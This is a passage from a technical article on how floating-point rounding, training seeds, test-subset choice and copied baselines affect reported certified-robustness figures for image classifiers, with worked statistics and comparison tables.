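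A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting proof is valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues showed that it may not hold for the network as it runs. They built networks with a hidden component that detects the precision or order of the additions and changes the output accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. In an ordinary network, which is not designed to mislead verifiers, rounding should matter only for the few images whose proved margin is about as small as the rounding error.

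*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* by Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) reports that 3% of verifiers' verdicts are wrong. It provides 912 small verification tasks, written in C, with known answers. One task concerns SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which should never fall as $x$ rises. In single precision, however, it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

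On average, the eight programs in this test were correct on 11% of tasks and wrong on 3%, and they mostly gave no answer on the rest. About one in five of their definite verdicts was therefore wrong. But these are general tools for checking C code, and nobody uses them to measure certified accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites the 3% without mentioning what kind of tools they are. The same work has a smaller but more relevant result. Manino and colleagues translated 208 refuted tasks from the verification competition into C, and for two of them (about 1%) they could not reproduce any of the known counterexamples.

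### Hardware in the 2025 competition

The organisers of the 2025 competition ran into the same problem. A verifier that reports an unstable prediction has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. Kaulen and colleagues report that the same counterexample sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware, so it refuted the property on one machine but not on another. They had not seen this in earlier years. They published two sets of scores, one strict and one that accepts a counterexample if it misses by no more than a millionth.

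The main track had 62 wrong or unsupported answers under the strict rule and 495 under the tolerant one. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which tests sample points and whose developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound. The strict scores must also have counted at least 19 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks as both proved and refuted, since NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of NNV's proofs became errors, and it dropped from first to last on that benchmark. On large networks, NNV can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the wrong proofs better than rounding does.

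The stronger verifiers lost few proofs or none. All 1,493 of α,β-CROWN's proofs counted under both rules, and PyRAT lost two of 1,074. NeuralSAT lost 12 and CORA lost 18, all on a benchmark that uses hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. These numbers show how much the scores depend on the tolerance, but they do not directly measure the effect of hardware, because each team's program ran on only one type of machine.

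### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Smoothing has its own rounding problem. Its proof assumes that shifting an image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount and changes nothing else, but in single precision, the last digits of a noisy pixel can also reveal the original value.

Suppose a noisy pixel has a value near 0.1. If the original pixel was 0, the noise was about 0.1, and single-precision numbers of that size are multiples of $2^{-27}$. If the original was 1, the noise was about −0.9, and numbers of that size are multiples of $2^{-24}$, so the noisy pixel is too. A pixel that started at 0 would give a multiple of $2^{-24}$ only about one time in eight, provided the noise generator uses all available digits. By checking many pixels, a network could tell the two originals apart almost with certainty. Someone could build a network that classifies noisy copies of the certified image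 correctly but misclassifies noisy copies of a slightly shifted one, and its certificate would be false. A normally trained network is unlikely to learn to do this.

Different hardware can also change a few votes, but the effect is small. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, changing ten of 100,000 votes moves the certified radius by about 0.0003. Drawing fresh noise typically moves it ten times as much.

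### Comparison with the error from choosing images

The table compares some of these differences with sampling error, using CTBench's CIFAR-10 results at 2/255. The last column is the number of random test images at which an estimate of the full-test-set figure would have a 95% margin of error equal to the difference.

| Source of the difference | Size in points | Random images for an equal margin |
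|---|---|---|
| IBP or MN-BAB, on the MTL-IBP network | 63.8 | Fewer than 10 |
| IBP or MN-BAB, on the IBP network | 1.8 | 2,300 |
| Undecided images as failures or successes, MTL-IBP network | 3.3 | 760 |
| Published or CTBench figure for IBP training | 3.1 | 880 |
| MN-BAB alone or together with OVAL | At most 0.15 | 9,750 |

With 500 random images, the margin of error is about four points, which is larger than every difference in the table except the one between a loose and a complete verifier on the MTL-IBP network. But a larger sample would not remove any of these differences, because they come from the verifier, the counting rule or the baseline. Rounding affects certified accuracy much less. If it invalidated two in every 1,000 certificates, roughly the share PyRAT lost in the competition, a certified accuracy of 64% would fall by about 0.1 points.

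## Variation between training runs

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training images. The training seed fixes these choices, so the same code with another seed produces another network with a different certified accuracy. This variation matters for a claim that a training method reaches 64%, because the claim is a prediction about networks that other people will train, and a single network is only one sample. It does not affect a claim about one released network, since users will run that same network. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe this as the difference between an artifact and the procedure that created it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times so that others could test claims about the procedure.

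### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

Minh Le and Phuong Cao studied the effect of the seed in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small four-layer networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in NASA photographs of Mars. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images of each dataset at several ℓ∞ perturbation sizes, with five minutes per image.

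Accuracy varied little between the MNIST networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a perturbation size of 0.007, however, the share of images certified had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, about the same as for numbers picked at random between 0 and 100. The highest and lowest shares were 83 points apart. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for the certified share.

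Accuracy varied less between runs than the certified share, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. This rule keeps the accuracies close together whatever the seed. Their certified share also differs slightly from certified accuracy, because it counts every prediction that cannot change, including wrong ones. This hardly matters on MNIST but could raise the Mars figures.

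### What two halves of 50 images can show

Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that gives above-average robustness on some images does so on others. They correlated the ten networks' results on the first 50 of the 100 images with their results on the last 50. The lowest correlation was 0.966 on MNIST and 0.311 on the Mars images. They conclude that a network with above-average robustness on one test set may not be above average on another.

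The low correlation has a simpler explanation. A network's result on 50 images is its true level plus an error that depends on which images happen to suit it. If $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the true levels and $\sigma_h$ that of the error on one half, the expected correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_h^2}.$$

If networks truly differ by four points and each half adds an error of six, then $r = 16/(16+36) = 0.31$. If they differ by 20 points, the same error gives $r = 0.92$. The error on all 100 images has half the variance of the error on 50, so true differences account for $2r/(1+r)$ of the variance between networks on all 100. The last two columns of the table apply this to Le and Cao's results. All figures except the correlations are in percentage points.

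| Dataset and perturbation size | Mean certified | Standard deviation across networks | Correlation of halves | Estimated true differences | Estimated error from 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 | 20.3 | 2.7 |
| Mars, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
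| Mars, 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.416 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Mars, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Mars, 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.455 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Mars, 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.576 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Mars, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 | 10.9 | 4.6 |

The error from the images is similar on both datasets, but the spread between networks differs, and that difference alone is enough to produce the low correlations. By the same formula, the Mars networks at 0.0006 would correlate at about 0.9 on halves of 1,000 images. These estimates are rough because a correlation computed from only ten networks is imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

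Le and Cao took the idea of the split from Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), which studied ordinary accuracy on a much larger scale. Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks for 64 passes through the data and compared their accuracy on the odd-numbered and even-numbered test images. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. On all 10,000 images, the networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that their true accuracies differed by only 0.03 points.

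Le and Cao doubt that this applies to certified robustness, and expect that adding test images would reduce the variation only slightly. They are right for MNIST, but the estimates in the table suggest that a very large test set would remove 9% to 53% of the variance for the Mars networks, depending on the perturbation size.

### Why the spread was so large

Le and Cao chose perturbation sizes at which the certified share falls from high to low. At a size small enough for every network to pass on every image, the spread between networks would be zero. On MNIST, the mean certified share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in perturbation size, so a spread of 28.9 points means that the networks reach the same share at sizes about 0.001 apart, or 14% of 0.007. The same calculation, using the estimated true differences, gives about 12% for the Mars networks at 0.0006. Seeds therefore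 matter about equally on the two datasets relative to the perturbation size, and the MNIST spread looks larger mainly because the curve is steeper.

Le and Cao also trained the networks with the ordinary classification loss, not for robustness, and the perturbations they could certify were tiny. On MNIST, 0.007 is at most a fourteenth of the smallest perturbation size in CTBench. On the Mars images, even 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps. The ordinary loss does not control how easily a verifier can bound a network, so some of the variation may come from images the verifier could not decide rather than real differences in robustness.

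Stopping training at a fixed accuracy may also have added to the spread. Jordan found that networks trained for four passes had true accuracies 0.52 points apart, about 16 times the gap after 64 passes. If Le and Cao's rule stopped some networks before they had settled, longer training might reduce the spread.

### Networks trained for robustness

Repeated runs of certified training give much smaller spreads. Mao and colleagues trained three networks for each of their six methods in five settings. The table gives the mean certified accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

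| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.25 (0.03) | 93.82 (0.10) | 55.32 (0.68) | 34.99 (0.28) | 19.87 (0.19) |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.17 (0.05) | 93.84 (0.12) | 56.69 (0.58) | 32.49 (0.18) | 21.69 (0.42) |
| SABR | 98.42 (0.03) | 93.64 (0.06) | 63.62 (0.22) | 34.97 (0.62) | 21.14 (0.20) |
| TAPS | 98.50 (0.04) | 93.90 (0.11) | 61.37 (0.09) | 34.89 (0.40) | 21.54 (0.22) |
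| STAPS | 98.38 (0.10) | 93.60 (0.05) | 63.96 (0.27) | 35.32 (0.25) | 22.03 (0.25) |
| MTL-IBP | 98.31 (0.06) | 93.82 (0.21) | 64.00 (0.37) | 35.23 (0.18) | 27.49 (0.21) |

With only three seeds, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling the six methods narrows this range. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the pooled standard deviation is 0.42 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 if all six methods vary equally between seeds.

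These small spreads matter when methods are close. At 8/255, five of the six means lie within 0.43 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.2, so the data do not support a ranking of those five. MTL-IBP leads in CTBench's main results, but STAPS has the highest mean over three seeds.

The single-run main results are higher than the three-seed means in 23 of 30 cases, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Tuning is a likely reason, because someone who tries many settings with one seed tends to pick those that happen to work well with that seed.

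*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) gives a clear example of this effect across ten seeds of IBP training at a perturbation size of 0.3. Its main experiments used seed 10, with settings tuned on MNIST and reused for FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing.

| Dataset and network | Seed 10 | Mean of ten seeds | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 74.0% | 70.7% | 65.0–74.0% | 2.45 |
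| MNIST, convolutional | 86.8% | 86.1% | 85.0–86.8% | 0.56 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 40.4% | 41.5% | 38.8–45.0% | 1.82 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 52.0% | 51.3% | 50.0–52.2% | 0.86 |

On MNIST, seed 10 gives the best result of the ten seeds for both networks. On FashionMNIST, where nobody tuned the settings, it is below average for one network and ranks fourth for the other. The fully connected networks in the table vary by about two points, so certified training does not guarantee a spread below one point.

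For randomized smoothing, most of the evidence on variation between training runs comes from the average certified radius (ACR). The table shows Jeong and colleagues' results over five seeds at σ = 0.5, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | What it does in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | Adds random noise to images | 1.558 (0.0016) | 0.541 (0.011) |
| Stability training | Keeps predictions on noisy copies close to the clean one | 1.572 (0.0028) | 0.525 (0.021) |
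| SmoothAdv | Attacks the smoothed classifier | 1.687 (0.0007) | 0.701 (0.015) |
| MACER | Maximises the certified radius directly | 1.590 (0.0069) | 0.670 (0.005) |
| Consistency | Keeps predictions on noisy copies close to each other | 1.655 (0.0011) | 0.717 (0.003) |
| SmoothMix | Blends images with attacked versions | 1.693 (0.0007) | 0.736 (0.006) |
| CAT-RS | Demands more robustness on easy images | 1.700 (0.0005) | 0.753 (0.003) |

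The standard deviations are at most 0.4% of the mean on MNIST and between 0.4% and 4% on CIFAR-10. Because ACR is a mean radius, these figures can reasonably be compared with the 12% to 14% for Le and Cao's networks, though the two calculations are not identical. On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS leads SmoothMix by about five standard errors with five seeds each, but the same lead would be 2.4 standard errors with one seed each.

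Certified accuracy can vary little between training runs even where it falls steeply with radius. *SmoothMix* (2021) reports five-seed results for certified accuracy at individual radii on MNIST. With plain noise training at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy falls from 89.8% at radius 1.0 to 67.8% at radius 1.5, yet the standard deviation at 1.5 is only 0.16 points. The largest standard deviation for any method and radius is 0.75 points.

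Results vary more between runs on CIFAR-10. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports standard deviations in clean accuracy of 0.61, 0.40 and 1.86 points at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, over nine runs each. Lyu and colleagues' networks varied by up to 2.6 points on the full test set.

### Are published gains smaller than the seed effect?

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers, none of which gives a confidence interval, and recorded the largest improvement each paper claimed. These improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, with a median of 5, and all are smaller than the largest spread on either of Le and Cao's datasets. They conclude that such improvements are probably no larger than the seed effect and so are unconvincing.

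Their statistical test on the Mars data supports this only weakly. In the test, the standard deviation is significantly above 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not significantly above 9.85 (p = 0.17). The test uses the largest of six values, 11.8 points, and does not correct for choosing the largest. The other values are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 published gains are larger than 6.3.

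A more serious problem is that the spread comes from networks unlike those in the surveyed papers. Mao and colleagues' repeated runs allow a direct comparison for two of the papers. The paper that introduced CROWN-IBP has the largest gain in the survey, 9.85 points, and the one that introduced SABR has a gain of 7.26 points. Neither method has a standard deviation above 0.62 points in the repeated runs, so both gains are more than ten times the standard deviation. Le and Cao are right that papers should report uncertainty, but their experiment does not show that the published gains are noise. Determining whether the smaller gains are noise would require repeated runs of the methods concerned.

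### Combining the two errors

Suppose someone trains $K$ networks with a method, certifies the same $m$ random images with each, and reports the mean. As an estimate for all networks the method could produce and all possible images, this mean has the variance

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K\,m}.$$

The terms cover the same three sources of error as the earlier formula for a single network's result: differences between networks, images that are easy or hard for all of them, and images that suit only some. More images leave the first term unchanged, just as more seeds leave the second. Because $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_c^2$ cannot exceed $p(1-p)$, a simple and slightly cautious standard error is

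$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{K}+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}.$$

The table applies it to three cases, in percentage points.

| Case | $\sigma_a$ | 1 network, 500 images | 10 networks, 500 images | 1 network, 10,000 images | 10 networks, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary training, Mars at 0.0006 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
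| Ordinary training, MNIST at 0.007 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 9.4 | 28.8 | 9.1 |

With certified training and 500 images, nine additional networks hardly reduce the error, and the computing time would be better used on more images. For the ordinary MNIST networks, adding networks would be a better use of the time than adding images.

Per-image records from several networks make it possible to estimate $\sigma_a^2$ without splitting the images. If $q_i$ is the share of the method's networks that certify image $i$, Jordan's formula gives

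$$\sigma_a^2=\frac{m}{m-1}\left[\text{Var}_s(\hat p_s)-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i(1-q_i)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the variance of the networks' results on the $m$ images. The second is the variance they would have if results on different images were independent and no network were better than another. With only a few networks, the variance $q_i(1-q_i)$ needs the usual correction factor $K/(K-1)$.

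### How many seeds are enough

Comparing two methods on the same large test set requires about $15.7\,\sigma_a^2/d^2$ networks per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ at the 5% significance level.

| Standard deviation across seeds | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (typical of certified training on CIFAR-10) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 (the largest in CTBench) | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
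| 2.5 (fully connected IBP networks on MNIST) | 99 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 4.1 (ordinary training, Mars) | 264 | 66 | 11 | 3 |
| 29 (ordinary training, MNIST) | 13,200 | 3,300 | 530 | 130 |

The formula assumes the spread is known, so answers below about five are too low. Three networks per method is a sensible minimum if nobody has measured the spread before. For networks like Le and Cao's on MNIST, settling a comparison at one perturbation size would take more seeds than is practical. Comparing the perturbation sizes at which each network reaches, say, 50% would be more informative.

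Certifying a single released network does not require training more networks with different seeds. But if its developers trained ten and kept the best, they should certify it on images they did not use to choose it, because the best score of the ten is partly due to luck.

When the per-image records of all networks are available, a procedure by Sellam and colleagues can handle both errors without a formula. It draws networks and test examples at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the two methods, and repeats this many times. Both methods must use the same redrawn examples each time. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the supposedly better method loses. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT, with 25 networks for each and 60 occupations as test examples, redrawing only the networks gave p = 0.005 and redrawing only the occupations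 gave p = 0.053. Redrawing both gave p = 0.132, so a difference that looked highly significant when only the networks were redrawn could be due to chance.

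## Comparing a result with published figures

Papers on certification usually list new results beside figures copied from earlier papers. Their comparison tables seldom state which images, noise draws or verifier were used for each figure. Two rows can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the methods, without the table showing it.

### One row from 2019 to 2026

Cohen and colleagues' table of CIFAR-10 results has a row for each of four noise levels. Later papers give the method a single row, with 61%, 43%, 32% and 22% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Each figure is the best that any noise level reaches at that radius. The 61% comes from the network with σ = 0.25 and the other three from the one with σ = 0.50, so no single network has all four.

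In the same year, Salman, Yang and colleagues included this line in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, beside the results of SmoothAdv, their method of training on images altered to fool the smoothed classifier. They state in a footnote that, like Cohen and colleagues, they certified the full CIFAR-10 test set. At radius 1.5 they give the older method 13%, where the original table and the released summary both have 14%. They also list figures for radii 1.75 to 2.25, where the original table has none, so part of the line must come from another source, such as the published curves.

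Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, copied the line from the paper on DensePure, an earlier method. They say the figures are the same as in the original papers, but at least two lines differ. For SmoothAdv, their table has 68%, 41% and 32% at radii 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0, where Salman and colleagues reported 73%, 48% and 38%. For the 2019 method, the last figure has changed from 22% to 23%.

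The 23% may come from a different run. Cohen and colleagues' paper gives 22% for the full test set, but their released summary, which covers 500 images, gives 23%. The copied line also gives 75% accuracy at radius 0 for what must be the σ = 0.25 network. The paper gives 77% for that network, and the released record gives 74.8%. But the 61% at radius 0.25 matches the paper and not the released 60%. The line therefore seems to mix results on 10,000 images with results on 500, and a reader could not tell this from the 2024 table.

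Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, ran the 2019 method themselves. With the best noise level at each radius, they got 59%, 38%, 28% and 15%, up to seven points below the published results. Their own method, CEAR, combines several networks, and the best of its four variants at each radius certifies 65%, 51%, 36% and 25%. That is 6 to 13 points above the baseline they ran, but only 3 to 8 points above the published one. Rerunning a baseline lets researchers match the images and noise draws, but the new model may be trained less well than the original, a problem that CTBench's retuned baselines also revealed.

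The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. "Not given" means that the main text of the paper has no figure.

| Method and source | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | Images | Noise draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Plain smoothing, copied by Salman and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Plain smoothing, copied by Chen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 32 | 23 | Apparently 10,000 and 500 | 100,000 |
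| Plain smoothing, run by Sadig and colleagues | 59 | 38 | 28 | 15 | Not given | Not given |
| SmoothAdv, Salman and colleagues | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 10,000 | Not given |
| CEAR, Sadig and colleagues | 65 | 51 | 36 | 25 | Not given | Not given |
| Diffusion classifier, Chen and colleagues | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 | 512 | 10,000 |

Readers can sometimes infer a missing setting, such as the number of noise draws, from the results. Sadig and colleagues' baseline still certifies some images at radius 1.75 (3.5σ) when σ = 0.50. When σ = 0.25, none of their methods certifies any image at radius 1.0 (4σ), even on MNIST, where at least 87% of images pass at 3σ. The largest possible radius must therefore lie between 3.5σ and 4σ. With α = 0.001, this requires between about 30,000 and 218,000 draws, which is consistent with the usual 100,000.

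### When the same radius means something else

The image size can also be left out when figures are copied from one paper to another. Chen and colleagues' 2024 ImageNet table gives plain smoothing a certified accuracy of 26.6% at radius 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues reported 49% in 2019. The 2024 figure is for images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the 2019 figure is for full-size images.

Cohen and colleagues explain why certified radii depend on image size. A smoothed classifier for small images can also classify images twice as wide and high if each block of two by two pixels is first averaged. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the noise added to the large image can have twice the standard deviation σ and still produce the same votes. The certified radius is proportional to σ, so it doubles too. A radius of 0.5 is therefore harder to certify on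 small images.

The formula for the radius can vary too. CERTIFY assumes the worst case, in which every vote that the leading class does not get goes to a single rival. A less cautious formula uses the runner-up's actual share $p_B$ as well as the leader's share $p_A$:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up has 10%, the radius calculated from both shares is 0.77σ, while CERTIFY's formula, which uses only the top class's share, gives 0.25σ. Neither figure allows for sampling error. The gain is usually much smaller because most of the remaining votes tend to go to one class, as Cohen and colleagues found.

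The less cautious formula also needs confidence bounds for several classes at once. Splitting α equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes each bound much looser. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, get tighter bounds by merging unlikely classes, which typically leaves three to five groups. They compared the kinds of bound on the same network, with 10,000 draws per image, on 500 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Any difference between their curves therefore comes from the bounds and the formula, but someone who copied a single curve as "plain smoothing" would attribute it to the network.

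Another curve from Delattre and colleagues uses an estimate of how quickly the network's output can change near an image. Nobody has proved that the estimate is high enough, so the curve is not a guarantee. They say clearly that it is an approximation, but a single number taken from it would look like any other certified accuracy.

### Ten thousand draws against a hundred thousand

Chen and colleagues turn a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, into a classifier. Classifying one noisy copy takes up to 1,000 steps for each of the ten classes, so they limited certification to 512 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 draws per image. They compared the results with earlier ones that used 100,000 draws, noting that the smaller number of draws puts their own method at a disadvantage.

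The disadvantage depends on the radius. At radius 0.75, their results come from σ = 0.25, so the radius is 3σ, close to the largest that 10,000 draws can certify. Using fewer draws there has about the same effect as raising the radius by 0.07. Their certified accuracy falls by about 65 points per unit of radius in this region, so using fewer draws lowers certified accuracy by almost five points. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.8 points at radius 0.5 and 0.3 at radius 0.25.

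| Difference from the earlier results | Effect on the new method's lead |
|---|---|
| 10,000 draws instead of 100,000 | Makes it too small, by up to about five points |
| 512 images instead of the full test set | Makes it too large or too small, typically by about two points |
| SmoothAdv copied with lower figures | Makes the lead over SmoothAdv too large, by five to seven points |

The last difference matters most at radius 1.0, where the new method leads SmoothAdv by 6.2 points in the table but by only 0.2 points against the figure Salman and colleagues reported.

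Diffusion denoised smoothing, by Carlini and colleagues, gives a rough check on the estimated drop in certified accuracy from using fewer draws. The method removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary network classifies it. Chen and colleagues' table lists it at 41.6% at radius 0.75, a figure copied from a run with 100,000 draws. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ran the method with 10,000 draws and got 35.3% at σ = 0.25. The gap is 6.3 points, and the calculation above predicts about six when applied to their curve. The two runs may also differ in their images, so the close agreement is partly luck.

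Sun and colleagues reran the baselines and certified all the methods in their main tables with 10,000 draws and α = 0.001. The comparisons within each table are therefore fair in this respect, but the baseline figures are not comparable with results at 100,000 draws. In a table of such results, diffusion denoised smoothing would appear with 38.2% at radius 0.75 instead of 41.6%, even with the best noise level.

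### Different images or the same images

Suppose two papers each certify 500 images, and both results are near 60%. If the images are separate random draws, the errors of the two figures add up:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{500}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{500}}\approx 3.1\text{ points}$$

The difference between two results has to exceed about six points to be significant at the 5% level. Chen and colleagues report leads over DensePure of 5.6, 6.1 and 4.1 points at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If DensePure's figures came from a different 500 images, these leads would be 2.2, 2.1 and 1.3 standard errors. The lead at radius 0.75 would probably be larger if both methods had used the same number of noise draws.

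A paired comparison, in which both methods run on the same images, is more precise. An invented example with 500 images shows why:

| | B certifies the image | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A certifies the image | 275 | 35 |
| A does not | 25 | 165 |

Method A certifies 310 of the 500 images (62%) and method B certifies 300 (60%). They agree on 440 images. Of the other 60, only A certifies 35 and only B certifies 25, so the difference is (35 − 25)/500, or 2 points. By the earlier formula for two methods on the same images, this 12% disagreement gives a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.12-0.02^2)/500}$, or about 1.5 points, which is half of what it would be with separate images.

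McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If neither method were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. Sixty tosses give 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so 35 is not unusual. If only A certifies $b$ of the images and only B certifies $c$, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{10}{\sqrt{60}}\approx1.3,$$

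and significance at the 5% level requires about 1.96. Chance alone produces a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time.

The same two percentages can also be good evidence. If the methods disagreed on only 14 images, 12 in favour of A and two in favour of B, the difference would still be two points, but chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. Someone who knows only that the methods certified 62% and 60% of the same 500 images can't tell these cases apart, because the number of disagreements could be anything from 10 to 390, and $z$ anything from 0.5 to 3.2. Published tables rarely give enough information to tell, since even standard errors were uncommon in the 11 papers surveyed.

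Even without per-image records, a reader can convert Sun and colleagues' ImageNet percentages into numbers of images. All 24 non-zero figures in their table are multiples of 0.2%, as expected with 500 images. At radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, they report gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over the best earlier method that adapts the noise to each image. These gains are relative. The absolute gains are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points, or 24, 35 and 14 images.

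If both methods ran on the same 500 images, the first lead is significant unless they disagreed on more than about 150 images, and the second unless they disagreed on more than about 320. The third is significant only if they disagreed on at most about 50. The first two leads are therefore probably not just due to luck in which images were chosen, but the third might be.

When certified accuracy is near 60%, estimating the difference between two methods with a 95% margin of error of two points takes about 4,600 random images per method if the methods use separate images. If both methods use the same images and disagree on 12% of them, about 1,150 are enough. With these sample sizes, a true difference of two points would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many images.

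### The best of twenty blocks

A choice among subsets can shift a published figure without any intent to deceive. The CIFAR-10 test set divides into 20 contiguous blocks of 500 images. Suppose a method certifies 60% of the full set and the order of the images carries no information. Results on the blocks then scatter around 60% by chance. With $k$ blocks of $m$ images, the best one is expected to lie above the full-set figure by about

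$$E_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}},$$

where $E_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 blocks, $E_k$ is 1.87 and the square root is 2.2 points, so the best block gives about 64%. The worst gives about 56%.

| Images per block | Number of blocks | Expected lead of the best block |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 7.8 points |
| 500 | 20 | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 points |
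| 2,500 | 4 | 1.0 point |

The choice of block can matter even if nobody searches for the best one. If 20 groups tested the same method on different blocks and reported honestly, their results would average 60%, but readers looking for the state of the art would pick out the highest figure, and later tables would copy it. A single researcher can produce part of the same effect by switching blocks whenever a result looks suspiciously low and staying with one that looks right. This is a calculation of what chance can do, not evidence of how any particular paper chose its images.

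### If everyone uses the same 500 images

One argument for small subsets is that everyone certifies the same 500 images, so an easy or hard selection affects all methods alike. This is a good argument for comparing methods within that set, since the differences between methods were steady in Lyu and colleagues' results.

The argument does not apply to comparisons between papers that use different sets. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used 512 images, Delattre and colleagues used 1,000, and Salman and colleagues used all 10,000. Even when papers share a subset, the absolute figures remain uncertain. If the 500 images are harder than the full test set, every method might score about three points too low, and all the papers would understate the share of images a method can protect.

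Ordinary accuracy shows the same contrast between rankings and levels. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested dozens of existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the classifiers hardly changed. Classifiers with similar accuracy sometimes swapped places. For example, the best classifier on the original ImageNet test set came third on the new one, and the fourth came first.

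Average accuracy depended heavily on how they selected the images. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, and removed incorrectly labelled images from each. The versions differed in how often human annotators had matched the photographs to their classes. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for the version with the most similar matching rate, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the photographs that annotators had matched most often.

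Repeated use of one subset creates another risk. Researchers who tune a method on the same images for years may keep changes that happen to suit those images and do nothing for others. Recht and colleagues looked for this by splitting the change in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors on all the images each procedure could have produced. The first part comes from fitting the old test set, the second from differences between the procedures, and the third from sampling error in the new set.

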